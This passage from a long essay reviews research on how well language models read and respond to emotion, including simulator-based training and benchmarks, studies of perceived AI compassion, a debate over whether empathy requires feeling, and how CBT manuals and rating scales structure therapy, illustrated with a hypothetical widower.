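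*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method beyond comforting people. Its 2,222 scenarios also include winning back trust after a mistake, getting to know someone, and holding a boundary when the user pushes against it. The simulator tracks two numbers, how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage with the model. Each scenario has a starting point, a realistic target and a point of failure. Suppose a user's upset score starts at 75, the target is 30, and the conversation ends at 48. The score has fallen by 27 of the 45 points needed, which gives 0.6. If willingness to engage rises from 15 to 29 with a target of 50, that gives 14/35, or 0.4. The average is 0.5, which Zhu and colleagues report as +50. A negative score means the user ended up worse off than they started.

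The simulator also shows which replies helped. During training, Zhu and colleagues gave each reply credit for how much more it improved the user's state than the average reply in that conversation. If four replies changed the state by +3, −1, +2 and 0, the average is +1, so they get +2, −2, +1 and −1. With this method, the model Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4, compared with −4.9 when the reward came only at the end of the conversation.

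Zhu and colleagues checked whether the trained model had only learned to please a single simulator. When a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played the users, the trained model scored +16.6, down from +22.4 but far above its original −23.7. It also improved on two outside tests. The simulators ranked the untrained models in a similar order to more than 4,000 human judgements, although each simulator favoured its own model. On the hardest task, holding a boundary, all 15 untrained models left the user worse off on average, and Qwen3-8B improved only from −21.4 to +0.2 after training.

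A model trained only on mathematics might not learn about emotion this way. Wang and colleagues credit their gains to the rewards, because nobody had fine-tuned Qwen on emotional support. But Qwen's pretraining used a broad range of web text, which must have included plenty of comforting, quarrelling and complaining. Five hundred scenarios seem too few to teach all that from nothing, so the training probably drew out and organised what Qwen had already learned.

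Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes produces a good reply for the reward to strengthen. A model that had read only proofs would hardly ever produce one. Even if it did, the mood scores would come from a simulator that had learned about people from human text, so they would reflect that knowledge even though they are numbers from 0 to 100.

### The missing experiment

A convincing experiment would pretrain several models that differ only in their text. Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, provide a template. They trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 different corpora with up to 100 billion tokens. They also repeated the training with three random seeds, which shows how much scores vary by luck. Five corpora would be enough for a first answer about emotion:

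| Training text | What a good social score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Formal data and science without psychology | The test needs little knowledge of people |
| The same, plus psychology, medicine and nursing | Third-person descriptions teach a lot |
| Everything except fiction, forums and dialogue | Other ordinary writing can replace them |
| The corpus above, plus treatment manuals | Manuals help, if the score beats the row above |
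| Everything | This is the standard for comparison |

The first corpus is roughly what Hubinger's STEM AI would train on. The researchers should replace the text they remove so that all five corpora have the same number of tokens. Otherwise a model might do worse just because it was trained on less text. Wettig and colleagues' classifiers, which already label web pages by format, could do much of the sorting. Some emotional content would remain in court judgments, biographies and interviews quoted in papers, and the researchers should estimate how much.

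Manuals need special treatment because there are so few of them. A manual of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so a thousand of them would make up about 0.13% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Researchers could repeat the manuals several times or save them for the end of training. They would need a control model trained on the same amount of extra text from another field, such as cardiology handbooks. If the manuals helped no more than the handbooks, any benefit would have little to do with their therapeutic content.

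It would be better to start with tests that need no conversation, because to compare the models' conversations, the researchers would first have to fine-tune them on dialogue, which would put back some of what they had removed. They could check whether each model gives "grateful" a higher probability than "angry" after the story about Carson's tools. They could also run the same emotional stories through every model and look for Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors. If the vectors formed without fiction or forums, and responded to the Tylenol dose, that would be fairly strong evidence that other text can teach emotion concepts.

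Small differences in the results would be weak evidence. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined *DataDecide*, which tests how well small models predict the best corpus for larger ones. It found that the measure of agreement used there never guarantees that the chosen corpus is within one point of the best. Wettig and colleagues warn that their mixtures may not carry over to larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters is also too weak to provide much evidence about therapy. The researchers would have to repeat the most informative comparisons with larger models, perhaps with 7 billion parameters like those of Kandpal and colleagues, before it made sense to show the models the widower's message and judge their replies.

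## How well do current models read emotion, and must they feel it?

Language models now beat most people on written tests of emotional intelligence. They are much less reliable at telling what a particular person feels during a real conversation, although people may find that hard too. Raters often judge a model's replies more compassionate than those of trained helpers, but they value the replies less when they learn that an AI wrote them. Researchers disagree about whether it matters that the AI felt nothing while writing them.

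### Tests written for people

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists had designed for people. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

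| Test | What the test-taker does | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Names a likely emotion or its cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Picks the best way to handle an upsetting situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks two thoughts they would have when upset at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
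| GECo Management | Picks how they would treat an upset colleague or client | 20% | 45% | 75% |

In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer, relief, comes from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people judge events. According to the theory, people feel relief when something unpleasant ends.

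The 25-point gap probably exaggerates the models' lead. In both GECo tests, people say what they themselves would think or do. One item describes a boss who complains just after you finish a big project, and anyone who admits to thinking "he's always unfair to me" loses marks. A model has no boss, so it can simply pick the healthiest thoughts. People scored only six points above chance on that test, which surely understates what they know about coping with a bad day at work.

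The gap between models and people also depends on which people take the test. Williams and Rosman compared models with psychology students, who averaged 71% on the STEU, while GPT-4o scored 80%. Three models got full marks on the study's stories about white lies and double bluffs, but the highest-scoring human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds.

The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since the STEU and STEM items are available online. But they did best on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard, on average, as the originals. Another group compared the new scenarios with the old ones, and Schlegel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT-4 hadn't just paraphrased the old ones. The models clearly contain a lot of knowledge about what people typically feel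 and how they can cope with it.

### From a test item to a conversation

The widower's message would make an easy test item: "A man of 74 whose wife has died insists he is fine but has stopped making dinner. Is he most likely to feel proud, amused, lonely, jealous or relieved?" Almost any current model would choose "lonely". But whoever wrote the item has already picked out the relevant facts, revealed that there is an emotion to find, and included it among the answers.

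In a real conversation, he might mention dinner once, among other topics, and nobody would ask the system what he feels. Ten messages later he might say that he has given away the good saucepans. The system would have to connect the two remarks and decide whether to say anything. It would also have to allow for the possibility that he isn't typical and, for example, just has a toothache. The test has one correct answer because it is about what most people would feel.

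In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on emotions people show and emotions they hide. All nine did worse on the hidden ones. In English, the best model identified 60% of the apparent emotions, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt wronged, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues say that models often mistake restrained resistance for hurt.

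Some of the difficulty may come from the wording of the items. GPT-5 identified 58% of hidden emotions when the scenarios were in Chinese but only 32% when the same scenarios were in English.

Recognising emotions also didn't guarantee a good conversation. GPT-5 had the second-best English score on the questions with right answers, but came eighth out of nine when Lv and colleagues compared the models' conversations in pairs. Excluding draws, it won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, which had scored lower on the questions. In one Chinese scenario, a woman makes a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband comes home late without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The model Doubao pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not her most important day. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her a list of options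 for communicating with him.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and politics, and tagged their own emotions along the way from a list of 20 words. Another 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then predicted the tags in each conversation, turn by turn.

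Lubrano and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of the model's tags that are right with the share of the user's tags that the model finds. Suppose a user tags "nervous" and "ashamed", and the model predicts "nervous", "upset" and "scared". A third of the model's tags are right and it has found half of the user's, so its F1 is 0.4. Ten of the 11 models scored between 0.13 and 0.14. Giving partial credit for similar emotions raised the scores to only 0.23 to 0.28.

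These scores are far below 81%, but the task is much harder. "Nervous" and "jittery" count as separate answers, and users didn't have to tag everything they felt. The list is a standard one in psychology, but it doesn't include "sad" or "lonely", so even someone who understood the widower perfectly would struggle to describe him with it.

The differences between users may matter more for care. The average score with partial credit was 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and all 11 models showed this gap. Models also did worse in conversations that left the user in a lower mood. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the gap could come from one or two people who were hard to read. If the gap is real, models are worse at reading the people most likely to need a therapy tool.

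The models also had trouble predicting which reply a user would prefer. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the user's favourite of two replies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people who tried this on seven of the conversations scored between 50% and 72%, so strangers reading a transcript may not be much better at this than a good model. Most models didn't score better overall when given the user's psychological profile and starting mood.

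The order of the leading models depends on who is judging. When Zhu and colleagues tested models on simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with GPT-5.4 close behind. Claude scored +56.5 out of 100 at comforting people but −14.6 at holding a boundary under pressure. Human judges, however, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude fourth. Gemini often used phrases like "let's figure this out together", while Claude more often spoke as an outside helper.

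### What a voice adds

A talking device in the widower's kitchen could also use his tone of voice. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBT-Audio* that a patient who says "I'm fine" in a flat, withdrawn voice may mean something different from one who says it calmly. They took 1,802 patient turns from 96 recordings of CBT sessions on YouTube and had ten open models rate the patient's distress from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Each model rated every turn from the audio alone, from the transcript alone and from both together.

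Adding the audio to the transcript made eight of the ten models more accurate, four of them significantly, but the improvements were small. Gemma-4-E4B, the most accurate model, was off by an average of 0.746 levels with the transcript alone and 0.720 with both. It came within one level of the reference rating 90% of the time, but this standard is generous, because a program that always answered 3 would miss only the calmest and most distressed turns.

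Audio was most useful when the words and the voice disagreed. One patient said she could no longer be bothered to try. She sounded close to tears, and two of the three leading models inferred less distress from the transcript than her voice showed. Another rated her anxiety at nine but was laughing, and models that had only the audio came closest to the correct rating of calm. Audio could also mislead the models, which seem to have mistaken one patient's excitement for distress when she finished a hard exercise and said "I feel proud" in a lifted voice.

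These results may not carry over to real patients, because actors, trainees and clinicians played the patients in the recordings. The reference ratings came from another AI model, GPT-audio, which was instructed to use vocal evidence, and this could have favoured models that heard the audio. Five experts rated 194 of the clips, and their consensus was within one level of the reference rating 81% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the models' errors may be on clips where nobody could be sure how distressed the speaker was.

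### Raters find AI more compassionate

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. They read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated how compassionate the replies were on a five-point scale. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten people recruited online. In the last two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line who were trained to support distressed callers.

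Raters favored the AI replies in every experiment. In the first experiment to include the crisis volunteers, 247 raters gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. Raters preferred the AI reply 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written each reply, and still preferred it 62% of the time when they did. Its lead in compassion also fell when they knew, from 0.83 points to 0.38. In the final experiment, raters also found the AI replies more understanding, validating and caring.

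This doesn't show that GPT-4 would be better on a crisis line. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can hear a caller hesitate and adjust what they say, but here they wrote one reply to a stranger's story. Raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the people recruited online, so the task probably didn't measure what the volunteers had learned in training. The raters were also bystanders, who could judge only whether a reply sounded comforting.

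Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks the explanation is fairly mundane. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares it to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many people's guesses beats most individual guesses. A model trained on text from a huge number of people comforting each other can produce something like their average, without the clumsy remarks any one of them might make. On this view, the compassion in the replies comes from the people who wrote the training text.

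### The same words with a different label

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested how much the source of a reply matters when the words stay the same. Participants described emotional situations of their own and received AI-written replies, but some were told that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative emotion afterwards.

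Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes one of these studies, which had 725 participants. They wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply, and then rated the reply. Labelling it as human raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time someone who believes a person wrote the reply will give a higher rating than someone who believes an AI did. The human label also raised a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust by 0.43 standard deviations.

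Zhao, a PhD student at Stanford, repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people she could include, the label's effect on empathy was 0.47 standard deviations. The label clearly affected how much people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. Its effect on how well they felt understood was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the label mattered mostly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

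Rubin and colleagues also found that replies labelled as human seemed less empathic to participants who suspected that the person had used AI to write them, although nobody had suggested this to the participants. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages between people may come to feel hollow if everyone assumes that AI wrote them.

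An AI label doesn't necessarily make people prefer a human reply, because the AI's reply may be better written. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people received replies to their own messages and rated how heard they felt. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies did equally well, so the AI's better wording roughly offset the effect of the label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, reports that people still tend to choose a human, even if they have to wait.

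### Does anybody have to feel anything?

Inzlicht and Perry agree on these findings but emphasise different things. Inzlicht and Ovsyannikova argue that empathy happens between two parties and that the recipient can benefit even if the other party is an AI that feels nothing. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues that real human empathy is a signal of how close someone is to us and how far we can rely on them in future, and that the signal is weaker when empathy takes little effort or is automated. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern and the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather go further and argue that care requires someone who is moved by the patient and gives something up for them.

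An AI might need feelings to read people accurately, to help them, or to be honest with them, and the evidence differs for each.

Feelings could improve accuracy by directing attention. Unease may lead a doctor to ask one more question when a patient insists that all is well. But feelings can also mislead. The widower's daughter is grieving too, and may assume he is missing dinner out of grief when his dentures hurt. The test results show that a system can know a great deal about emotion even when there is no good evidence that it feels any. Williams and Rosman gave models a questionnaire on affective empathy, and the best three scored 12 to 14, compared with about 44 for psychology students. These scores are weak evidence about what the models feel, because a model's description of itself depends on how its developers trained it. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found inside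 Claude don't settle whether it feels emotion either, since a system can represent fear without feeling it.

Models probably don't need to feel emotion to read it accurately. Training with simulated users greatly improved a small model's handling of emotional conversations, and it seems unlikely that it did so by giving the model feelings. Models' poor results on hidden emotions could suggest that feeling is necessary, but they have simpler explanations, such as ambiguous answers, missing tone of voice and how little the models know about the person. Nobody has tested whether feeling is necessary in long conversations with people who are hiding something.

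Nobody felt anything while writing the replies in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, including the replies labelled as human. People benefited more from those replies because they falsely believed that a person had written them. The label experiments therefore don't show that people benefit only from real feeling, though they are often taken as evidence for it. In a short exchange, believing that somebody cares is enough, and even people who know that an AI is replying can feel heard.

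Perry's argument is stronger over months. If a neighbour tells the widower that his evenings sound hard, he learns that she might invite him to Sunday lunch. A chatbot can easily write the same sentence to a million people, so it gives him no reason to expect an invitation. This fits the trial in which texting a fellow student relieved loneliness better than texting a supportive chatbot. But here the lunch itself helps him, and a neighbour who acted out of duty would still be company. A care aid could offer something similar if it reliably got a nurse to call when he stopped eating, whether or not it felt anything.

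It is also unclear how much the helper has to sacrifice. A therapist gets paid, and her patients can still believe that she cares about them. Human empathy also runs out, so crisis volunteers and nurses often hold some back to protect themselves. Williams and Rosman consider an AI's ability to offer support without emotional fatigue an advantage. This matters most to people who need support in the middle of the night and have nobody to call.

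The argument that models must feel emotion is strongest when it comes to honesty. A model that says "My heart aches for you" is saying something false if it feels no ache. In one of Lv and colleagues' scenarios, a user hides under the blankets while their parents argue about divorce, and Gemini offers "a hug, a tight hug". They praise the reply as natural and close to what a good friend would write, but Gemini can't hug anyone. Training a model on such judgements will tend to make it claim feelings and a body.

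In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo. Placebos work partly through what patients believe, which suggests an awkward incentive for companies, since letting users forget that a product is an AI could make it more comforting. The label experiments suggest that a system that is honest about being an AI might lose fairly little of its power to comfort if it concentrates on showing that it has understood, because the label matters least there. A system that feels nothing could honestly tell the widower that many people find the evenings hardest after a death, and ask what his used to be like, but it could not honestly say "I know just how you feel."

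## What does a CBT manual teach, and what does it assume?

A CBT manual teaches a theory of what keeps people depressed, an order for each session and a set of exercises. Its sample dialogues also show how depressed people talk and how a therapist might answer them. But it assumes a reader who can already tell when a patient is hiding something, and it leaves many of the hardest decisions to that reader.

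*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression in Veterans and Military Servicemembers* (Wenzel, Brown and Karlin, 2011) is a manual of more than 150 pages written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It follows four fictional patients, based on real ones, through a treatment that typically takes about 16 sessions. *Individual Therapy Manual for Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Depression* (Munoz and Miranda, 2000) describes a shorter treatment of 8 to 12 sessions.

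### Why people stay depressed

In the cognitive half of the theory, a situation sets off an automatic thought, which shapes what a person feels and does. An automatic thought is a quick judgement that people often don't notice. Jack and Kate, two of the fictional patients, have lost their jobs and have troubled relationships with their families. Jack thinks the world has cheated him, gets angry and ignores his wife and children. Kate thinks she is a horrible person whose life means nothing, and she stays in bed. Automatic thoughts grow out of core beliefs, such as "I'm unlovable", and out of rules that follow from them. The widower's rule might be "If nobody needs me to do a thing, there's no point in doing it."

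In the behavioural half, people who have dropped rewarding activities feel worse, and then do even less. Wenzel and colleagues give three reasons why rewards may run out: few are available, the person lacks the skills to get them, or they no longer bring much pleasure. The widower could fit any of these, and each calls for different help. His wife may have been most of his company, he may not know how to invite a neighbour round, or he may sit down to a good meal and barely taste it.

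The therapist combines the two halves in a case formulation, a working explanation of the individual patient. The form has boxes for early experiences, core beliefs, rules, ways of coping and three recent situations. Filling them in takes some inference. Jack's father beat him, and other children teased him. Many children who go through this come to believe they don't deserve love, so his therapist guesses that Jack believes it too, though he hasn't said so. She marks the guess as tentative and doesn't mention it to him, since it could feel threatening so early in therapy.

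### The order of a session

Wenzel and colleagues give therapists a checklist for each session. With the widower, it might go like this:

| Step | What the therapist does | With the widower |
|---|---|---|
| Mood check | Looks at a depression questionnaire he has just filled in | His score is up, mainly on appetite and loss of interest |
| Bridge | Asks what he remembers from last time | "Something about a diary" |
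| Agenda | Agrees with him on one or two problems | Evenings, then his daughter's visit |
| Homework review | Asks what he learned from it | He kept the diary until Thursday |
| Discussion | Works on each problem, with regular summaries | They look at what happens at six o'clock |
| New homework | Plans it with him, including what might get in the way | Soup and toast on two evenings |
| Summary and feedback | Asks what he will take away | "I'm worse when I don't eat" |

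A program could easily follow this order, but some of the advice depends on knowing how people treat someone who is trying to help them. Wenzel and colleagues tell therapists to ask what was most helpful about the session, not whether it was helpful, because patients usually say yes. The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980), co-written by the treatment's originator, Aaron Beck, adds that depressed patients often say they understand something just to be compliant. The same politeness could inflate the ratings users give a chatbot.

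Homework often goes wrong. Jack is supposed to eat dinner with his wife one evening, but he doesn't. His therapist asks what got in the way and learns that he is lonely, but that his marriage is probably his worst relationship. They decide that he will visit a neighbour who is fixing his truck instead. Nothing on the checklist would lead a therapist to replace the dinner with this visit.

### Keeping a diary of activities

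Many veterans do better if they change their behaviour before examining their thoughts, so the VA manual covers behavioural techniques first. The main one is behavioural activation, which means getting people to do rewarding things again. For a week, patients write down each hour's activity and score it from 0 to 10 for pleasure and for mastery, a sense of having accomplished something. They also score their mood each day.

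Kate believed that sleep did her good. In her diary, her pleasure rating for sleep fell from 5 on the first day to 2 on the last. Her mood rating was 0 or 1 for the first four days, much of which she spent in bed, and rose to 4 on the Sunday, when she went to church and had lunch at her mother's.

The diary needs careful interpretation. On the Saturday, Kate went for a walk, which she rated 4 for pleasure, and then sat on a park bench watching children play, which she rated 0. Her therapist suspected that the children reminded her of her own, whom her husband had taken to another state. Under a rule such as "get out of the house more", sitting on the bench would have counted as progress. The widower might react the same way to the supermarket where he and his wife used to shop.

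### Questions instead of arguments

CBT therapists try not to argue with patients. They ask questions that help patients test a thought and reach their own conclusion, a method called guided discovery. In one of Young and Beck's examples, a patient says he can't concentrate on anything any more. The therapist hands him a newspaper article and asks how much of it he will be able to read. He predicts one paragraph but reads all eight. He then says only that his concentration isn't as good as it was, and the therapist agrees. Young and Beck stress that the therapist stayed neutral about the prediction, because patients' predictions are sometimes right.

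They contrast this with trainees who sound like high-pressure salesmen. In their example, a student says "I think I'm just stupid", and the therapist replies with reasons why that can't be true. A chatbot that hurries to reassure people makes much the same mistake.

The manuals give some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that gentle questions steer people without their noticing. Young and Beck admit that there is often a fine line between guiding a patient and persuading one. Claire, a pilot in the VA manual who has lost part of a leg, spends her time studying for a flying exam although the military may never let her fly again. Her therapist thinks this could harm her but hides that opinion and asks questions until she suggests ringing a friend. Claire still chooses the activity herself, and the newspaper experiment could have had the opposite result. Whether the method respects the patient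 seems to depend on whether the therapist would accept an unexpected answer.

### A thought record for the widower

A thought record is a worksheet for answering these questions. The VA's full version has five columns: situation, emotion, automatic thought, alternative response and outcome. Other versions add a rating of how strongly the person believes the thought, and separate spaces for the evidence for and against it. Suppose the widower fills in one of these other versions with his therapist.

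| Part | What he writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Tuesday, six o'clock. Got the pan out, saw the empty chair, put the pan away. |
| Automatic thought | There's no point cooking for one. (Believe it 90%) |
| Emotion | Sad, 80 out of 100. Lonely, 75. |
| Evidence for | Nobody else will eat it. I threw half away last time. |
| Evidence against | I slept better on Sunday after my daughter's stew. On Monday I only had biscuits and felt rotten by nine. I cooked for myself when my wife was in hospital. |
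| Balanced thought | It isn't the same without her, and a big meal is a waste. But I feel better when I eat, so something small is worth making. (Believe it 75%) |
| New ratings | "No point": 50%. Sad, 60. Lonely, 70. |

The balanced thought keeps the true part of the original, that he is cooking for one, so it isn't especially cheerful. His belief that there is no point has fallen by 40 points and his sadness by 20, which may be enough to get him to try the soup. Being alone isn't an error in his thinking, so it makes sense that his loneliness has hardly changed, and he may need company more than help with his thoughts.

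A small change can also mean that the therapist has worked on the wrong thought. Claire thinks her life will be meaningless if she can't fly. She comes up with a sensible alternative, but her sadness falls only from 100 to 85. When her therapist asks why, she says she doubts she has the energy to train for another career. They examine that thought too, and her sadness falls to 40 or 50. The widower may also have a more painful thought behind the one about cooking, such as "Nobody would notice if I stopped eating." The form can't produce that thought, so somebody has to suspect it is there and ask.

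They also have to ask him questions without suggesting the answers. Young and Beck call it "clairvoyance" when a therapist volunteers thoughts that the patient hasn't mentioned. A wrong guess wastes time, and even a right one does little to teach patients to find such thoughts on their own. If other methods fail, the therapist can offer several possibilities and let the patient choose. Language models can guess fluently at a bereaved man's thoughts, so developers may have to train them to hold back.

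### What the therapist has to judge

None of these exercises can show for certain whether "I'm fine" is true. The questionnaire is a useful check, because patients may tick a box for something they wouldn't say aloud. But they can also tick the boxes for "fine" or hand the form back blank, as Michael, one of the VA's fictional patients, does. Young and Beck expect therapists to notice feelings that patients don't put into words, such as anger in the way someone describes an event, but offer no general method for doing so.

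Therapists have more guidance on suicide risk. Wenzel and colleagues say that a score of 1 or more on the questionnaire's suicide item, or 2 or more on its hopelessness item, may call for further assessment. They list 22 risk factors and 12 protective ones, including a recent stressful event, feeling like a burden to the family, and having supportive people around. They give no formula for adding these up, so the therapist decides how much danger the patient is in and records the reasons. One risk factor is an abrupt change for better or worse. If the widower has been miserable for weeks and suddenly says he is fine, he may be recovering, or he may have decided to die.

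The advice on when to stop questioning and listen is less detailed. Many therapists ask Wenzel and colleagues when to focus on understanding the patient and when to focus on changing something. They answer that therapists should use the case formulation to choose whatever will move the patient forward. This is reasonable advice for therapists who can already tell what that is. An experienced therapist, for example, will probably pause the exercise and listen if the widower starts to cry while working on the evidence column.

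The sample dialogues help more than the rules do, because they often give the therapist's reasons in brackets. When Claire predicts that people will pity her, a note explains that the therapist is ignoring this for now to keep to the homework. Another points out that Jack first said his attitude hadn't affected his life, but now says it has served him well. Ordinary transcripts lack such notes, so these dialogues may be the most useful part of the manual for teaching a model judgement. But some notes describe things a text chatbot can't do, such as showing sympathy with a facial expression.

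Manual writers also assume that readers have other training. VA therapists attend a workshop and then consult weekly with an expert. Another VA manual, *Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Beehler, Murphy and colleagues, 2016), states at the front that it is for qualified clinicians only.

### How raters score a session

Supervisors and researchers commonly use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) to check how well someone delivers CBT. It has 11 items, and a rater scores each from 0 to 6 after listening to a session. Training programmes and trials usually treat a total of 40 out of 66 as the threshold for competence.

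Six items cover general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover CBT itself: guided discovery, focusing on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, use of techniques, and homework. Understanding is worth as many points as any technique. Raters score whole sessions, but single replies to the widower can give an idea of the levels of understanding that Young and Beck describe.

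| Score | Level of understanding | A reply at roughly this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Misses even the obvious | "Great. What shall we work on?" |
| 2 | Repeats the words but misses what is behind them | "You're fine, but you've stopped making dinner." |
| 4 | Grasps his point of view | "Dinner sounds like more effort than it's worth just now." |
| 6 | Also conveys sympathy skilfully and can predict how and why he reacts | "I wonder if six o'clock is hard, with nobody to call to the table. Have I got that right?" |

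A therapist could in theory score 0 for both understanding and interpersonal effectiveness and still total 54, but this would be very difficult in practice. Young and Beck argue that therapists who misread a patient will aim their techniques at thoughts that don't matter much to him, which would also lose them points on the technical items.

CBT's standard treats understanding and warmth as skills that a therapist has to show. Young and Beck want therapists to be genuine, but raters can score only what they see and hear, so a system that feels nothing could in principle get full marks. Young and Beck also state that a therapist can score highly on any item even if the patient doesn't change.

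A total of 40 is hard to reach. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 17 role-played sessions, which licensed professionals had put on YouTube, on six of the items. The therapists averaged 3.6 per item, which would give just under 40 across all 11. Their highest score was 4.35, for interpersonal effectiveness. A human expert might have scored them differently.

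Experts also disagree. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, cite an early study that found the scale moderately reliable (0.59). They had two licensed CBT practitioners score short sessions between AI therapists and simulated patients. Agreement, measured from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.72 for pacing and 0.61 for understanding, but only 0.35 for techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery. The practitioners ranked the sessions more similarly than these figures suggest, with a correlation of 0.54 for guided discovery, so one of them may simply have been stricter. Still, guided discovery is central to CBT, and it seems hard to define well enough for two experts to give it the same score.

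### Do manuals make therapy rigid?

Critics say manuals lead therapists to follow the plan instead of the patient. A therapist might introduce the thought record in session five as planned, even if that session falls on the anniversary of the death of the patient's wife. They also argue that much of a good therapist's skill is tacit, meaning the therapist can use it but couldn't write it down. The very weak link between adherence to a manual and outcomes gives the critics some support.

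The psychologist Philip Kendall, who developed a widely used treatment for anxious children, answered with the phrase "flexibility within fidelity", meaning that therapists should keep the parts that make a treatment work and adapt the rest to the person. For the widower, planning rewarding activities would be essential, but the activity could be cooking, joining a lunch club or having breakfast at a café.

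The VA manual fits Kendall's description fairly well. When Michael objects to the questionnaire, his therapist asks him to rate his depression from 0 to 10 instead. Jack hates the word "homework", so his therapist calls it "practice". Wenzel and colleagues consider a collaborative relationship more important than completing every part of the session, but they want therapists to hear from the patient before changing the structure. Some rating scales allow for flexibility too. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, used a 60-item scale for CBT with people who have psychosis, on which supervisors can mark a step as "appropriately omitted". That counts in the therapist's favour, just as rightly including a step does.

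Rigidity therefore seems to come more from how some people use manuals than from the manuals themselves. The argument about tacit skill is harder to answer, and Young and Beck largely concede it. They write that it is extremely difficult to specify what makes the use of a technique skilful, and that rating it takes a lot of clinical judgement and experience. Pillai and colleagues class 36 of the 60 items on the psychosis scale as needing inference, because a rater can't observe them directly. Two expert supervisors agreed well when they rated the same ten sessions, so trained people can share such judgements, but the supervisors had learned to make them from more than a text.

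A flexible manual is also harder to use for a reader without this skill, because the reader has to know when to skip or change a step. A machine could follow a rigid manual more easily, but a rigid manual would probably be worse for the widower.

### Other references

Motivational interviewing is for people who aren't sure they want to change. The therapist asks questions that get them to voice their own reasons for changing, and avoids pressing other people's reasons on them. Wenzel and colleagues use parts of it with Jack, who thinks other people are the problem. His therapist sympathises without agreeing, asks where he would like to be in three to six months, and offers to help with his first goal, a full-time job. With the widower, a therapist using this approach might ask what he misses about dinner before suggesting recipes.

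A suicide safety plan is closer to a fixed procedure. The therapist and patient write an ordered list of steps for a crisis: ways of coping, company to seek out, and people and services to ask for help. A care aid could store the list and read it out at three in the morning. But somebody has to write it with the widower beforehand and find out, for example, that he would never ring his daughter at night because he doesn't want to worry her.

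Diagnostic manuals classify disorders but don't teach treatment. The best known are the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. In the American manual, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks. At least one must be low mood or loss of interest, and the others include a change in appetite or weight. A system could learn from these criteria to ask the widower how long he has been skipping dinner and whether he still enjoys anything, but it would learn very little about what to say when he answers.

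## Does giving a model a manual make it a better therapist?

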